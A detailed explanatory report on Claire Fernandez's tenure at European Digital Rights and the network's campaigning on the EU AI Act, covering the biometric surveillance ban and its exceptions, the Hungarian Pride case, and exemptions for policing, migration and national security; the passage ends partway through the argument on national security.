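# Claire Fernandez and European Digital Rights on the EU AI Act

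## Claire Fernandez, EDRi and their first response to the AI Act

Claire Fernandez is a human rights advocate who ran European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital and human rights organisations, from November 2018 to June 2025. During that time, the European Union drafted and adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. EDRi led a large civil society coalition on the law and criticised it from the day the draft appeared, mostly for what it would let police, border authorities and companies do.

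Fernandez worked on minority rights before she moved into technology. Between 2008 and 2010 she worked in Bosnia and Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body, advising local authorities on good governance and minorities. She then advised the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. As a consultant she also ran a campaign for the Open Society Foundations on reform of the European Court of Human Rights. From February 2013 she was deputy director of the European Network Against Racism (ENAR). EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018) describes this career, which included hardly any work on technology. Sarah Chander, who later led EDRi's work on AI, had also worked at ENAR.

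### EDRi and the job of its director

EDRi is an association of associations. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 full members at the end of 2025, plus 12 affiliates and 9 observers. They range from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to Statewatch, which monitors policing and borders. The members meet once a year in a General Assembly, which elects the board and adopts the strategy. An office of about twenty people in Brussels does most of the lobbying on EU law.

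Foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, provided 72% of EDRi's €2.47 million income in 2025. Companies gave another 17%, which is fair to ask about when a group campaigns against corporate influence. The largest corporate donor was Vodafone Germany, which gave €250,000. None of the big AI developers is listed as a donor.

EDRi's executive director is responsible for strategy, finances and daily management, while others do most of the speaking on particular laws. Looking back on her tenure in *EDRi's leadership transition* (2024), Fernandez described her mandate as growth, a clear strategy and "bursting" the digital rights bubble, by which she meant connecting a specialist field with wider movements. The results she lists include a coalition of more than 150 organisations calling for an AI Act that respects human rights, and Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric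 mass surveillance. She also wrote that the budget had almost tripled and the Brussels team had doubled. This is a departing director's account of her own record, and its claims about size are easier to check than those about influence.

Fernandez's departure in June 2025 was planned. In EDRi's *Dear Claire* (2024), board president Andrej Petrovski recalled that she had always spoken of staying five or six years. He also praised her for strengthening the management team, so that the heads of policy, campaigns and membership firmly led their own teams. Before she left, the General Assembly appointed Amber Sinha, a former director of the Centre for Internet and Society in India, to succeed her. The three heads ran the office until Sinha started in December.

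Statements about the Act should therefore be attributed to whoever put their name to them. Fernandez is responsible for what she wrote, co-signed or said. Chander and Ella Jakubowska, who worked on biometrics, are responsible for their own quotes, and EDRi is responsible for its unsigned releases. A joint letter represents the coalition behind it. What EDRi has published since June 2025 is not evidence of Fernandez's views, because she no longer ran the organisation.

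### The law and how the EU made it

The AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for, and the duties grow with the risk.

- **Banned uses.** These include social scoring, some kinds of manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- **High-risk uses.** AI for hiring, exams, credit, policing, migration control and the courts is legal, but developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and build in human oversight.
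- **Transparency duties.** People must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter or a video game gets no new obligations.

Lawmakers later added a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that can serve many different tasks.

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose such a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on a single text. Each first settles its own position. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet behind closed doors in a "trilogue", and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

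The AI Act took more than four years to go from White Paper to law. The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February 2020, took comments until 14 June and released its draft on 21 April 2021, according to EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*. The Council agreed its position in December 2022. Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with a text that EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023) credited with strong rights protections. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and EDRi (2024) wrote in its newsletter that it might be "too early to celebrate". Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August, though most duties were to apply only later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus, which it presents as simplification.

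### Racism and unequal power

Fernandez's outlook is clearest in *Envisioning a Decolonised Digital Rights Field*, a short post from December 2020 that does not mention AI. She wrote it with Nani Jansen Reventlow, a human rights lawyer who then led the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights. The post describes a programme that their two organisations had started that year. After more than 50 conversations, they had just brought together 30 people from racial justice groups, digital rights groups and philanthropy and asked them to imagine the headlines of 2040. One headline had visitors touring a Silicon Valley Mausoleum. One theme that Fernandez and Jansen Reventlow reported was that oppression has its roots in "a history of domination and colonisation". In their own voice, they wrote that power imbalances and inequalities were growing.

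As part of the decolonising programme, EDRi audited its own policies for inclusion and equity. The programme also contained a legal argument, which Chander had made in *The First Steps to Decolonise Digital Rights* (2020). Chander wrote that digital rights groups defend a "user" with no particular race, sex or class, and that this user tends to resemble the people doing the defending. Data protection law has the same flaw. It works for an informed individual who can bring a claim about their own data, but it does much less for a neighbourhood that gets more police because software marked it as dangerous. The harm falls on a group, and individual residents may have no case.

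In her own name, Fernandez contributed the premise that technology's harms follow existing inequalities. Her forewords to EDRi's annual reports repeat it in passing. In EDRi's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), she and the then president, Anna Fielder, worried about the free expression of "groups at risk" under rules on terrorist content and about the power of the large platforms, but did not mention AI. In EDRi's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), she wrote that the field was "only starting to break silos". In the foreword to EDRi's *Annual Report* on 2022, she and Fielder tied the growth of police powers to racial profiling and to harm to "people on the move", the campaigners' term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. They also credited the EDRi-led coalition with making legislators more attentive to the most harmful uses of AI. In the report on 2024 (EDRi, 2025), where she signed as executive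 director for the last time, she worried that Europe's wish to depend less on Big Tech would end up feeding "profits, surveillance or war".

Only three of these texts touch on the Act: the 2022 foreword, the 2024 farewell account and Fernandez's article *Meet Europe's largest digital rights network shaping EU tech policy* (2024). The article asserts that EDRi's "fingerprints" are on every major EU technology law, but none of the three texts discusses a provision of the Act. They give Fernandez's view of where harm comes from and a claim to have influenced lawmakers, while the argument about what the law should contain comes from her colleagues.

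### What better data can repair

EDRi had made that argument nine months before the draft came out, in *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), a briefing for the Commission's action plan on racism. The briefing begins with proxies, which are data that indirectly reveal race. If race is deleted from a dataset, postcodes still carry much of that information because people of different backgrounds often live in different places. A predictive policing system, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, can therefore rate minority districts as dangerous without any data on race. Because the score looks objective, it is harder to challenge than an officer's hunch.

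One reply is that this is a measurement error that engineers can fix, and sometimes they can. In an invented example, two districts each have 100 offences, but police patrol the second twice as heavily and so record 40 offences there and 20 in the first. A model that assigns patrols by recorded crime will send two thirds of them to the second district. The next year's records will again show 40 and 20, so the model will seem to have been right. Adjusting the records for how heavily police patrolled gives both districts the same figure and removes the unfairness from the forecast.

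But EDRi had a second point, which adjusting these systems cannot address. They forecast a narrow range of offences, mostly petty crime and crime that grows out of poverty. Someone chose to include street theft in the model and leave out tax fraud, and correcting faulty data would not change that choice. If poverty really does produce more theft in one district, even a perfectly accurate model will send more police to the poor, and they will stop many residents who have done nothing. In the journalist Angela Chen's interview *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, Chander concluded that no "technical tweak" will prevent discriminatory results when such a system is used amid racial and class inequality, and so lawmakers should ban it.

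EDRi's favourite example is SyRI, a Dutch government system that drew up risk profiles to find benefit fraud, mainly in poor and migrant neighbourhoods. It fits the argument well because officials chose where to use it before any data came in. It also shows the argument's limits, because the Dutch court that stopped SyRI in February 2020 objected mainly that nobody could see or check how it worked. That leaves open whether the court would have allowed a transparent version. EDRi later also blamed SyRI for the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused some 30,000 families of fraud. That is doubtful, since the tax authority had its own risk model.

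The case for rules on data quality and testing is strongest where someone will make the decision anyway. Employers will still choose between applicants if hiring software is banned, and human recruiters discriminate too. As EDRi warned, a system that learns from past hiring decisions may well copy the prejudices behind those decisions. But a tester can give it thousands of matched applications and count the rejections by group, which is far harder to do with a manager. Mandatory testing ensures that someone does this and leaves a record that a regulator can use. AlgorithmWatch CH pointed to existing methods for countering discrimination in hiring software in its *Interview with Moira Daviet*, about an EU-funded research project on the problem.

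EDRi's argument also faces the difficulty that ordinary policing takes place amid the same inequality, so if that context were enough to justify a ban, it would justify bans on more than software. EDRi answered that AI discriminates on a larger scale and more opaquely than human decisions do. This may be true of a national fraud-detection system, but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence for each kind of use.

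Chander gave some ground. She told Chen that other uses on the high-risk list could perhaps be fixed with safeguards, and she did not claim to have researched every one. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and concerns which uses belong on which list. A reasonable way to sort them is to ask whether a use would be acceptable if the system were accurate and treated groups alike. Hiring software probably passes. Predictive policing is harder to judge, because a lot depends on whether the forecast leads to contact with a youth worker or to a stop-and-search. EDRi had already asked the Commission in its 2020 briefing to rule out predictive policing, AI at the border, and AI that determines access to essential public services, and said that putting a "human in the loop" would not be enough.

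### The response of 21 April 2021

The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) promised that the draft Act would guarantee people's safety and fundamental rights while "strengthening AI uptake, investment and innovation". EDRi responded the same day with *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021). Chander spoke for the network, alongside Lotte Houwing of its Dutch member Bits of Freedom, and Reuters (2021) quoted Chander. Fernandez does not appear in EDRi's release, and a targeted search found no comment from her that month.

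EDRi wanted a law but objected to what the draft left out. Chander welcomed the Commission's acceptance that some uses of AI need banning, and in August EDRi (2021) described the proposal as a "globally significant step".

EDRi thought the draft's bans were too narrow. The draft restricted police use of live facial recognition in public but allowed exceptions if a national law permitted them and each case was authorised. One exception covered a list of serious crimes that, Chander told Chen, ranged from murder and rape to "swindling". The ban did not cover local governments or companies. Two days after the draft's release, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, voiced a similar concern, regretting that the Commission had ignored calls for a moratorium on remote biometric identification, according to Pingen's *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence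 Act Proposal* (2021). The supervisor did praise the draft's risk-based approach.

EDRi also objected that the developers of most high-risk systems would check for themselves whether they had met the requirements. Chander asked why a use should be called high-risk if those who profit from it are trusted to judge their own compliance. The Commission had borrowed the method from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers certify many of their own goods and inspectors can step in later. That works tolerably well for faulty machines because people notice injuries, but an applicant wrongly screened out by software usually never finds out, so product safety law is a weaker precedent than it seems. Repeating a complaint from its 2020 briefing, EDRi said the draft "naively" relied on developers to find technical solutions to social problems, and shifted the blame onto them and away from the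 institutions that use the systems.

The remaining criticism was that people harmed by AI would have no remedy, and it is the hardest to dispute from the text of the draft. The 2021 proposal regulated dealings between "providers", who build AI, and "users", the companies and authorities that deploy it. The people whom a system profiles were in neither group. Chander asked what rights someone would have after being wrongfully profiled. The draft gave individuals no right to complain, which left them to rely on data protection and equality law, and Chander had found those laws inadequate for group harms the year before. EDRi therefore asked Parliament to add collective redress, which lets many people bring a claim together, along with wider bans and full transparency for high-risk systems. Later that year 114 organisations took similar demands to the Council and Parliament. Their joint text,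 Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, stated as a premise that AI systems "exacerbate structural imbalances of power".

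## The ban on biometric surveillance and its exceptions

One of EDRi's demands, backed by a public petition, was that the AI Act ban biometric mass surveillance. EDRi uses this term for monitoring people in public by their faces or other bodily data without first singling out suspects. The usual tool is facial recognition software, which turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. The Act calls this remote biometric identification when it works at a distance. The rules depend heavily on whether it is done live, while people are still near the camera, or retrospectively, by searching recordings.

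### Reclaim Your Face

The petition came from Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations from 20 member states. It included digital rights groups, football supporters, a trade union body and advocates for Roma, Sinti and LGBTQ+ people. From January 2021 it used a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition procedure, to ask for a law against biometric mass surveillance. The target was one million signatures in 17 months, with a minimum number in at least seven countries, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* Reaching it would have obliged the Commission to meet the organisers and reply formally, though not to propose a law.

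The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of the target. In *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), Reclaim Your Face pointed out that it had refused to buy targeted advertising, which all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used. That may explain part of the shortfall. But almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany, so the campaign had found little support in most other countries.

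Some of the successes the campaign claimed elsewhere are easy to trace. The German city of Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would flag unusual behaviour after the local Chaos Computer Club complained. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a company with a huge database of faces, €20 million after complaints from coalition members and others. The claim that the campaign got a ban into the Commission's draft is harder to check. The week before the draft came out, about 60 members of Parliament asked for a much wider ban and used EDRi's definition of the practice, which suggests that the lobbying had some effect. Fernandez later counted the campaign among the results of her tenure.

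### Four versions of the rule

The rule changed at each stage of the negotiations.

| Text | Live identification in public places | Searching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Banned for police, except to find victims, avert grave threats or find suspects in 32 kinds of crime | Legal as a high-risk use |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned, except for police who have a judge's permission and are investigating a serious crime |
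| Political deal, December 2023 | Banned for police, except to find certain victims and suspects or prevent terrorist attacks | Allowed for police only to find suspects of serious crime |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned for police, except to find victims and missing people, avert grave threats or find suspects in 16 kinds of crime | Legal as a high-risk use, with extra conditions for police |

The Commission's draft left companies and local governments out of the ban. EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021) also objected that police could search footage afterwards. Parliament's text closed both gaps almost completely. In the trilogue, Parliament gave up the full ban on live identification in return for tighter exceptions.

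The 2021 draft would have let police look for suspects in any of 32 kinds of crime, including the "swindling" that Chander had singled out, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Article 5 cuts the list to 16, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, and raises the threshold to four years. EDRi's 2024 guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, describes the threshold as a minimum sentence of four years, which makes it sound stricter than it is. An offence qualifies if its maximum sentence is at least four years, even if courts usually impose far less.

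The rule on searching recordings, by contrast, became looser. EDRi understood the December deal to limit retrospective searches to suspects of serious crime, with "serious" still to be defined. Article 26 of the final Act, which sets out what users of high-risk systems must do, refers only to "a criminal offence". This change probably affects more people than any of the exceptions for live identification, since police have far more footage than live scanning equipment. Yet when EDRi published its guide in May 2024, the guide covered live identification at length and had only a placeholder for recordings.

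The final ban still covers only the police. A supermarket that scans its customers falls under data protection law instead, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) says that national authorities have already prohibited such uses under that law. EDRi takes this as confirmation that shops, casinos and town halls may never scan people this way, which is a hopeful reading because the recital only describes past decisions.

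The final *Article 5* prohibits biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their bodily data, when the aim is to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits gender, gender identity, health and disability, so a shop may still use a camera to guess which customers are women. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired images and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", a phrase vague enough for police to interpret broadly. A related ban, with fewer loopholes, covers AI systems that build databases of faces by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its product.

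### Scanning a square, today and yesterday

Suppose police expect a man wanted for armed robbery to cross a city square this afternoon, and they want cameras to check every face against his photograph. However serious the crime, the scan is illegal unless a national law permits this kind of search. A country may allow fewer exceptions than Article 5 does, or none, but it may not add any.

If such a law exists, police may scan for a man suspected of armed robbery, but not for a suspected pickpocket. They must weigh the harm that could result from not scanning against the effects on everyone who crosses the square, and they must limit the time and the area. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for. Before they start, they must assess the impact on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a court or an independent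 administrative authority. In an emergency, they may start before registering the system or getting permission, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The Act does not let them delay the impact assessment, although EDRi wrote that it does.

EDRi also warned that in some countries the administrative authority could be a police body, so police would be "marking their own homework". The Act requires the authority to be independent, which should rule this out, though a court may have to confirm it.

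Suppose the robbery happened in the square yesterday, and police want to identify a man in the footage by running his face through a database. Article 26 has no list of crimes and no four-year threshold, so it would apply even if the crime were shoplifting. Police normally need permission from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, to search recordings for a suspect. But Article 26 waives this for the first identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, which includes putting a name to the man in the footage. Police would need permission if they then wanted to trace him through recordings from other cameras.

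The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, so police could not list everyone who crossed a square the day before simply to keep a record. EDRi also argued that retrospective searches are in effect banned until a country adapts its own law. Article 26 contains no such condition, although data protection law requires police to have a legal basis.

There are reasons to treat recordings more leniently. The police start from a known crime, and an officer has time to check a match before anyone is stopped. But a search of old footage can reveal who attended a protest or visited a clinic as well as a live scan can, so it is hard to see why identifying someone from it should need no outside permission.

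### Whether the exceptions are narrow

Negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks. EDRi responded the next day with a release, *EU AI Act* (2023). In it, Chander acknowledged "some limited gains for human rights" but called the result "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Her colleague Jakubowska said the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". The release also listed complaints about predictive policing and emotion recognition.

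The negotiators defended the exceptions as narrow. Police could use live biometric scanning only to find victims, stop terrorist attacks or catch people suspected of serious crimes, and only with permission. EDRi conceded in the same release that the conditions were tighter than member states had wanted. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament who had helped get the Act passed, still made the same case as the negotiators in March 2025. According to *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (Zsiros, 2025), he said that police could not use the technology on peaceful protesters unless they were linked to crimes such as homicide or terrorism.

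Taken literally, Jakubowska's charge goes too far. The Act does not authorise any police force to scan anyone, and a recital says it is not meant to provide the legal basis that police need under data protection law. In its own guide, EDRi counts it as a win that live scanning without a national law is now plainly illegal. Jakubowska made a better version of the argument in EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024). She wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public and that the Act could become a "blueprint" for it. A government that wants the technology can now copy the exceptions into national law and say that Brussels has approved them. Opponents can still go to court, but they can no longer simply argue that EU law rules the practice out.

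The exceptions also limit whom police may look for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone. If 20,000 people cross a square and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, police looking for one person get about 20 false alarms and at most one correct match. Software that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would cut the false alarms to about two, but it would still scan all 20,000 people. EDRi cites trials in London in which the system was right only about 19% of the time. That figure matters less as the technology improves, but the objection to scanning everyone remains.

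Austria's government shared EDRi's objection. Before member states gave their final approval, it stated that the exceptions were "too far-reaching" and out of line with its understanding of proportionate interference with citizens' rights. The disagreement is over whether finding one dangerous person can justify checking a crowd. Many people would accept a two-hour search around one station for a kidnapped child. The case for environmental crime or sabotage is much weaker, and EDRi sensibly advised campaigners to get such offences struck from national laws.

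### Hungary's Pride marches

The ban's first serious test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march, set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) for taking part in a banned march, and let police use facial recognition for any petty offence. Taking part in a march does not come close to the exceptions listed in Article 5, which had applied since 2 February. Benifei called the plan illegal. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, telling Zsiros that its legality depended on whether police identified people live or afterwards.

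It was hard to say whether Hungary's system counted as live identification. Police send an image to a national forensic institute, where an algorithm compares it with photographs from identity cards and driving licences. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an EDRi member, produced a joint legal analysis with EDRi and two other groups. ECNL's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) maintained that the system did amount to live identification.

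The Act's definition supports ECNL if the matching is quick, because it counts matching after a short delay as live so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) treat a delay as significant, as a rule of thumb, once the person has probably left the place. A Pride march lasts for hours, so a match within minutes would break the law. A match made the following week would count as retrospective, and the conditions in Article 26 did not yet apply. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes.

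The Budapest march went ahead in June as a municipal event, with an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people, and the Pécs march went ahead in October despite a police ban that Hungary's highest court had upheld. According to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, people spotted facial recognition vans at both, and the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. Seeing such a van can frighten people away, which is a large part of what the campaigners feared, though it does not prove that police matched anyone's face. Before the Budapest march, nearly 50 groups had asked the Commission to act, and in October ECNL and two partners asked it to open infringement proceedings. After Hungary's change of government in 2026, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition there "remains unchallenged".

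The Hungarian case is weak evidence on whether the exceptions are too wide, since no exception covers petty offences. It supports EDRi's complaint of April 2021 that a ban on live identification alone encourages police to identify people later. It also shows that better drafting would not have been enough, because even a clear ban does little if nobody enforces it against a government.

In 2026 the pressure on the marches eased, mostly for reasons unrelated to the AI Act. In April the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Hungarian "child protection" law that had been the ground for banning Pride, and in May Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's. Police accepted that year's Budapest march, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee told peaceful participants in its legal guide, *Vonulj szabadon!* (2026), that they no longer risked a fine. But the facial recognition power was still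 in force in June, when six rights groups asked the government to repeal it, as HVG reported in *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The groups also wanted a public consultation on how serious an offence must be to justify using the technology.

On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) mentions no change to facial recognition. The vote removes the original reason for banning Pride, but the police's power to use facial recognition never depended on that reason, because it covers every petty offence, from littering to jaywalking.

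The AI Act's conditions on retrospective searches, which could have limited that power, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which include those conditions, until 2 December 2027. The proposal did not change the bans in Article 5, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. A delay would therefore extend the period in which the Act restricts police from scanning a march live but leaves searches of the footage a week later to data protection law.

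## The exemptions for migration, policing and national security

Claire Fernandez assessed the AI Act in a 2025 profile of EDRi by the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder that has given the network $1.02 million since 2022. She said the coalition had wanted limits on the most harmful uses of AI, especially in policing, migration control and the public sector, and had been "partially successful", with "a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control".

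That exception covers two of the three areas she had just named, so "partially successful" sounds generous, although the Act does apply to police and border authorities. Its high-risk list has separate entries for each, and many of their exemptions concern what they must publish and when they must start to comply. Fernandez did not mention national security, which the Act excludes completely, along with military and defence uses.

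### The exemptions, article by article

Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) pointed out that the Commission's 2021 draft had excluded only purely military systems. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a police force can qualify. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption considerably. According to a recital in the final text from the Council of the EU, a developer that sells one system for both intelligence work and policing has to follow the Act. An intelligence service may still use software made for the police for national security purposes without the Act applying to that use.

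Article 49 requires developers and public authorities to enter high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which will be public. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can read. In *Automating Authority*, a report for Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) accepted that there are grounds for keeping details of particular investigations secret, but argued that the public should still know what methods the police have. That seems right, because a suspect gains little from learning that a force owns a certain program, while a journalist who does not know about it cannot ask whether it works. Lawmakers could have made each system's name and purpose public and kept the rest closed.

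Article 111 gives extra time to the EU's large migration and policing databases. They include the Visa Information System; Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints; and ETIAS, which screens travellers who do not need a visa. AI that is running in these databases before 2 August 2027 does not have to comply until 31 December 2030. Jones and Lanneau call this a "total exemption" until then, but the bans in Article 5 already apply. The Commission's draft had set no deadline unless a system changed significantly, so the campaigners gained something here.

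Article 5 bans predictive policing only in part. It prohibits using AI to rate a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The high-risk list, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, allows tools that rate this risk "not solely" by profiling, so a program that combines a profile with a person's criminal record can be legal. Police may also use profiling to support an officer's judgement about someone whom verifiable facts already link to a crime. Because the ban concerns individuals, it generally does not cover software that forecasts crime by district, which can send more patrols to poor neighbourhoods. In April 2023, Chander and Smith wrote in *As AI Act vote nears* that lawmakers were moving to ban some systems that predict "where and by whom crimes may occur", but the final Act bans only some predictions about who will commit crimes.

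The ban on emotion recognition, which infers feelings from faces, voices or other bodily data, covers only workplaces and education. Elsewhere the Act classes the technology as high-risk, and police investigating crime need not tell people when they use it. Parliament's 2023 text would have banned it for police and border authorities too. As Jones and Lanneau report, the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the reason for the ban, an imbalance of power, applies even more strongly to policing and migration. This exemption is the hardest to defend, because an asylum seeker is less free to leave an interview than most employees are, and because the technology, if it is as unscientific as campaigners say, is no use to the police either.

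### Scoring a visa applicant

Suppose an immigration ministry buys software that reads visa and asylum applications and rates each applicant's risk of staying on illegally. The ban on crime prediction does not apply, because it covers criminal offences and not immigration control. The software counts as high-risk. Some developers can avoid that label by declaring that their product plays only a minor part in decisions, but this exception does not cover products that profile people.

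The developer has the usual duties for a high-risk system and certifies its own compliance. The ministry must assign trained staff to oversee the scores. Before first using the system, it must assess the likely effects on people's rights and send the results to the data protection authority. It must also tell applicants that AI is used in the decision. The usual visa and asylum procedures still apply, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

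The ministry does not have to publish any of this. Its register entry is closed to the public, and so is the summary of its rights assessment, although a public authority using AI for hiring would have to publish its own summary. Even in the closed section of the register, the developer does not have to describe what data the software uses or how it reaches a score.

Suppose the ministry refuses two people, one who sought asylum in Athens and one who applied for a visa in Accra. The asylum seeker can ask for an explanation of the software's role, unless another law restricts that right. The visa applicant has no such right under the Act, which protects only affected people in the EU. This is an odd limit for visa software, since most of the people it scores are abroad. Jones and Lanneau note that data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may still entitle the visa applicant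 to an explanation.

If the ministry says its scoring protects national security, little changes as long as the same system also handles ordinary applications, because its purpose is then not exclusively national security. But if an intelligence service scores the same applicants only to look for terrorists, the Act requires no rights assessment, registration or human oversight, and gives the applicants no right to an explanation. Data protection law could still apply, depending on where the service got its data.

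The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties and the conditions on searching recordings for faces until 2 December 2027. If the ministry installs its software before that date and nobody significantly redesigns it, the ministry has until 2 August 2030 to comply, which gives it a reason to buy early.

### #ProtectNotSurveil

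The coalition that fought these exemptions in migration is called #ProtectNotSurveil. It began as a working group within the wider AI Act coalition that EDRi had coordinated since 2020. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition* names the four people who steered it:

- Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi
- Sarah Chander, by then at the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice
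- Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights group
- Alyna Smith of PICUM, a network concerned with undocumented migrants

Rodelli recalled that some people in the digital rights field had argued that migration was not a digital rights issue. Fernandez had described much the same problem when she wrote about "bursting" the field's bubble.

About 190 organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and PICUM, signed an open letter to ask for changes to the Commission's draft. Privacy International's *Joint statement* reproduces the letter, and Chander and Smith repeated several of its demands before Parliament's vote in 2023.

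| Demand | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban AI that scores migrants for risk | Allows it as a high-risk use |
| Ban forecasts used to stop people reaching Europe | Allows them and leaves them off the high-risk list |
| Ban emotion recognition in migration | Allows it as a high-risk use |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | Does not count border control as a public space, so the ban on live scanning does not apply there |
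| Treat border surveillance and identity checks as high-risk | Does so for systems that detect or identify people, except when they verify travel documents |
| End special treatment for EU databases | Gives them until the end of 2030 |
| Require public rights assessments and registration | Requires both, but keeps them closed for migration authorities |

The campaigners failed to secure any of these four bans but had more success with paperwork requirements. Smith said she was proud of Parliament's position, which had taken up many of their demands, but called the final text "a disappointment in many ways". Rodelli said the final text let the authorities use supposedly prohibited systems "indiscriminately" against racialised people. This claim is too strong, because the bans on social scoring and on scraping faces from the internet have no exception for border authorities.

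A joint analysis by the wider coalition, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), is more precise, though it too may understate what the campaigners won. Its contributors, including Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, complained that the high-risk list omits fingerprint scanners. But the list covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people in migration control, which seems broad enough to include a scanner that police use for immigration checks.

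### France's campaign in the Council

Several of the exemptions match what national governments had asked for in private. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors, who prepare the Council's decisions. The three wrote it for Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists.

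According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, backed France at a later meeting. A source in Parliament told the journalists that this battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

Governments made other requests as the final talks approached. In October 2023 the ambassador of Spain, which was chairing the Council and already used predictive policing, called it an important tool for the police. Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic argued the following month against banning it completely. On 24 November France wrote that police had to be able to search for violent extremists by signs of their beliefs, such as a badge. On 29 November Denmark wanted any ban on emotion recognition to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.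 Greece asked for the facial recognition ban to exclude prisons and border zones, and a recital in the final Act excludes "prisons or border control" from its definition of public space.

These documents are good evidence of what governments wanted but weaker evidence that France caused the result. ECNL had been lobbying over national security since March 2022, eight months before the French statement, and the word "maintained" suggests the exclusion was already in the Council's text. France seems to have defended the exclusion and gathered support for it. The French government did not respond to the journalists' questions.

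The police lobbied as well. Jones and Lanneau obtained an EU planning document that credits the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, with "important changes in the Council position". One of these changes concerned the duty to publish the systems that police use. Police did get an exemption from that duty, though a lobby group has reason to exaggerate its influence.

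### The case for leaving out national security

The governments' main argument for the national security exemption is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's recital on the exemption cites this article, along with security services' particular operational needs and their own national rules. On this view, EU rules on how an intelligence service tests and documents its software would interfere in work that the treaties leave to governments.

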